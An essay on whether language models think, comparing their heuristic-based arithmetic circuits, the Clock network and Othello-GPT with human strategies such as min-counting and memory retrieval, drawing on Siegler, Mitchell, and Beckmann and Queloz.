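When young children learn to add, they often begin by putting up fingers for both numbers and counting them all. Later they find shortcuts such as min-counting, where they might solve 3 + 5 by starting at 5 and counting on three. According to *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis* (2024), which relies on the work of the psychologist Robert Siegler, children usually use several tactics during the same period. With experience, retrieving the answer from memory becomes the most common tactic, followed by min-counting.

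In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of how a child chooses between memory and counting. Each time the child answers a problem, the link between the problem and that answer gets stronger, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 + 1 has a link of strength 0.8 to 3, while 4 + 3 has a link of 0.3 to 7 and links of 0.2 to both 6 and 8. The child also has a confidence threshold, say 0.5, and a limit on how long to search memory. For 2 + 1, the answer 3 comes to mind and passes the threshold, so the child says it. For 4 + 3, no answer can pass, so the child counts after one or more attempts to remember.

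In this simple model, unlike in the bag of heuristics, the strength of a retrieved answer determines whether the child uses it or switches to a slower and safer method. Shrager and Siegler later built a simulation that also discovers new strategies. It finds the same ones children do, in the same order, without trial and error.

Older children use several procedures rather than settling on one. In *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders both used a set of nine strategies for sums such as 34 + 68. Individual fifth graders used more of the nine than individual third graders did. One way to do this sum is to split both numbers, adding 30 and 60, then 4 and 8, to get 90 + 12. Another is to split only one, adding 60 to 34 and then 8 to 94. Adults also split the numbers in several ways.

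These strategies differ in kind from heuristic neurons. Splitting both numbers is a complete method that gives 102 by itself, whereas a neuron for results from 150 to 180 can't produce an answer alone. The human evidence shows that a thinker needn't rely on one algorithm for all sums, but many of the methods people choose between are themselves small algorithms. To make a fair comparison with heuristic neurons, we would have to know what nerve cells do when an adult recalls that 3 + 5 is 8.

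### Are fast answers retrieved or counted?

Most psychologists have held that adults simply remember the answers to small sums. *The Body of Evidence*, a review of research on how the brain represents meaning, takes this view. If this view is right, ordinary adults add single digits using something like a lookup table.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue instead that adults may solve the smallest sums by scanning along an ordered sequence of numbers, so fast that they don't notice doing it. Longer scans take more time, so response times should rise steadily with the size of the numbers. An earlier experiment by the two researchers and Kim Uittenhove found this pattern when both numbers were between 1 and 4. For sums in which one number was 1, response times rose by 28 milliseconds per unit of problem size in this range,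 but by only 7 milliseconds for somewhat larger sums. The researchers suggest that the fast procedure stops at 4 because people can attend to only about four items at once.

Chen and Campbell argued in 2018 that memory explains the same data, with larger sums taking longer because competing answers interfere with retrieval. When they left out sums that make 10, which are known to be unusually easy, and sums that make 9, which they thought might be easier because they are close to 10, the apparent boundary at 4 was much less clear. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that sums to 10 weren't especially fast in their experiment. They add that interference should also slow down the larger sums in the small range, but response times hardly changed with size when the answer was between 7 and 10.

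The boundary depends on a few problems, so leaving out two answers greatly affects the argument. Brain imaging adds some support for counting. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) reports that one region's response to the size of very small sums grows with age, whereas a shift from counting to memory might be expected to weaken it. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* (2020) says researchers haven't reached a consensus about addition.

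The argument from human arithmetic is weaker if the counting theory is right, because an adult who seems to recall 2 + 3 is then running an algorithm. But the argument survives, because the theory covers only the smallest sums and leaves room for memory in others. If people do retrieve some answers, then a thinker can answer a sum without working it out. That doesn't make retrieval itself thinking, since we call people thinkers for everything else they can do.

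### Checking, explaining and extending a method

An adult who mistakenly writes 226 − 68 = 148 can catch the error by adding 68 to 148 and getting 216 instead of 226. The same person can explain why borrowing works and learn to add hours on a clock after a short explanation. Having a set of strategies helps with this kind of control because a person can use one to check another.

Single-pass arithmetic offers much less. The systems discussed so far compare as follows:

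| | Pocket calculator | Clock network | Llama-3-8B in one pass | Schooled adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Any numbers that fit | One operation on 113 numbers | Four operations, with errors and a limited range | Numbers of any length, given paper and time |
| Integration | None | None | Some neurons serve symbols, code and words | Links sums to counting, money and measurement |
| Self-knowledge | None | None | Unknown | Partial |
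| Error correction | Repeats the same steps | No second attempt | No second attempt | Can use another method |

Adults only partly know how they do arithmetic, and may report remembering an answer they actually worked out by counting. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of mistake about how it had added 36 and 59, so the mistake counts less against the model than it first seems. It correctly described carrying, but had apparently used a different method. However, an adult who describes carrying can normally also use it on request and check an answer with it, and a single conversation about one sum doesn't test whether Claude can.

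A language model can attempt such checks when it writes out its working. For example, it can add 68 to its answer and start again if the result is wrong. The table shows no error correction, but that applies only to a single forward pass.

Extending a method to a new kind of problem is a further test. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallized understanding, which is fixed in a circuit during training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle after training. The Clock algorithm is crystallized, since the network would need more training to adapt if the modulus changed to 114. The best recent language models score very highly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a new rule from a few examples. Beckmann and Queloz's claim that language models typically have trouble with ARC-AGI is therefore out of date for those puzzles. The scores are evidence that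 a model can find some rules it wasn't taught, but they don't show how it finds them.

### A model of the domain

Those who think heuristics fall short often say that a thinker needs a model of its subject. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes such a model as causal, abstract, easy to use and relevant to the task, in contrast to a large set of statistical associations. She compares it to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Turning the orrery shows where the planets will be on many dates, so nobody has to store a separate answer for each.

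People have long worried about systems that rely on associations. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes an older network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. It had learned something about how doctors photograph lesions instead of what makes a lesion dangerous.

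Othello-GPT, the small transformer that predicts legal moves in a board game, is a harder case. It was trained only on lists of moves, but linear probes could read the contents of each square from its internal state with 99.5 per cent accuracy. When researchers edited that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell says the results impressed her, and that she and some colleagues tried and failed to disprove them.

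The local rules that seem to produce this board can be very specific. One neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Some of the rules conflict, and each can be wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which added circles to circles until the predicted positions of the planets were about right. She expects such a collection to fail in sufficiently new situations, such as on a ten-by-ten board.

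Her standard requires more than correct answers in a familiar range. For arithmetic, the equivalent of a larger board is a longer number or a different base, and heuristics that cover results up to 1,000 wouldn't obviously help there. The Clock network has the same problem, even though its method is compact and exact for every pair of numbers it can read. A general algorithm for one domain can be as hard to adapt as a bag of heuristics, so by this standard the difference between the two matters less than it seems.

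The heuristics in Othello-GPT also don't rule out a unified representation. Many local rules produce a representation of the board, which the network then uses to choose its moves. Beckmann and Queloz point out that when researchers removed every game with a particular opening from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the network still predicted legal moves in those games. In Llama-3.1-8B, narrow neurons may likewise produce a sum that later layers use as a single quantity. The integration that Mitchell asks for may lie in how a system uses a result, even if the way it obtains the result is untidy.

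Mitchell suspects that people also mix abstract models with heuristics. She suggests that our small working memory, slow processing and limited energy force us to find general ideas, because we can't learn huge numbers of special rules. If she is right, a larger network may have less need to understand a subject the way people do, even when it gives the same answers.

### Compact and connected mechanisms

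Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask for a single verdict on whether a language model understands. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels of it. At the lowest level, a model connects many descriptions of one thing, such as phrases and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. At the next, it connects different things in a fact, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of facts that change. The highest level is principled understanding, in which one principle unifies many facts. They attribute this level to the Clock network.

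On one account, the Clock network meets several conditions for understanding. The trigonometric identities it uses are true, connect all the sums in the table, take less storage than the separate answers, and let the network answer sums it has never seen. A bag of heuristics also has some understanding on this account, because a rule that covers thousands of sums connects them, but it has less than the Clock because it needs many separate rules.

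This grading explains why a network that has memorized a table seems to understand less than one that uses the Clock. But compactness may not be the right measure. The Clock network can't define a remainder, use addition to check subtraction or apply its principle to a different modulus. It uses one method for all the sums, but almost nothing in the network can draw on that method except the step that outputs an answer. A pupil who uses a clumsier method but knows why it works seems to understand more.

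Beckmann and Queloz recognise a related problem in large models, where a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms works side by side. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult each other. Other mechanisms can therefore outweigh a good one. For example, researchers found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible. A model readily accepts that all apples are fruits when the premises are "All apples are edible fruits" and "All edible fruits are fruits". It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument whose premises are that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

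People are also swayed by implausible premises. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that people, unlike models, can notice the pull of a heuristic, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They conclude that even when a model has a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding, we can't trust its answers as we trust those of someone who relies on such understanding.

This concern also applies to arithmetic. Nobody has shown that GPT-J or Llama-3-8B contains an exact adding circuit that heuristics then override. But if one exists, finding it would not be enough to credit the model with reliable understanding. Whether the model can be trusted also depends on which mechanism determines its answer, and on whether anything corrects that answer when the wrong mechanism determines it.

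### Minds made of small parts

Other thinkers deny any contrast between heuristics and thought. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which can think by itself. Dennett argued that any explanation of intelligence has to end in parts too simple to be intelligent, since otherwise it assumes what it is meant to explain. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes human judgement as a toolbox of quick rules that work because they fit the situations in which people use them. For instance, people who recognise the name of only one of two cities will often be right if they guess that it is the larger one.

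Together, these views are a strong reply to the claim that Llama-3-8B can't be thinking because it is "just" heuristics. Each of its neurons follows a narrow rule, but the whole model might still think, just as brains think although no single nerve cell understands anything.

But consisting of simple rules isn't enough to make a system think, since ELIZA and a building full of thermostats also consist of simple rules. If minds consist of mindless parts, the difference must lie in how those parts are arranged. Minsky's society includes agents that watch and restrain other agents. Gigerenzer's toolbox is useful only to someone who picks a suitable tool, and the children in Siegler's model turn to counting when no remembered answer is strong enough. In the last layers of Llama-3-8B, as Nikankin and colleagues describe them, the active neurons all contribute to the scores of possible answers,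 and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. This combines rules, but nothing in their account corresponds to choosing a rule or rejecting its result.

Generality and self-knowledge also matter less on these views than they do for Mitchell. A quick rule can be good if it works where people need it, and people use many such rules without being able to describe them. So Llama-3-8B's narrow heuristics and possible lack of self-knowledge don't count heavily against it. Integration and error correction matter more, because they depend on how the parts work together. The experiments on sums provide some evidence of integration, since the model uses the same neurons for problems in symbols, code and words, but they provide almost no evidence of error correction.

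### What sums can show about the whole system

Arithmetic is not representative of thought in general. People who never learned to add can still reason well about other things, and a calculator can add perfectly without being able to reason at all. The same may be true within language models. Removing certain weights from OLMo 2 7B, as Merullo and colleagues did, impaired arithmetic much more than logical reasoning. The two abilities evidently depend partly on different weights, so a discovery about how the model adds may not apply to how it reasons.

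Evidence about how models do arithmetic is most useful for refuting sweeping claims. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptical view that language models only match surface patterns in text, without grasping what underlies them. One clear case of a model computing an answer from the properties of numbers would refute this as a claim about everything models do. Similarly, the claim that models always find the general principle is false if even one ability rests on narrow rules. Neither result settles whether a model thinks, because that depends on how the rest of the system uses such abilities.

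The existing experiments also leave out most of what distinguishes a person doing sums from a calculator. The model gives one answer in one pass, so it has no opportunity to choose a method, check the result or try again. In a more informative study, researchers would let a model write out its working and insert a mistake, such as 226 − 68 = 148. If the model corrected it, they could trace whether the correction depends on adding 148 and 68, on redoing the subtraction, or only on having learned that a different number often follows the words "let me check".
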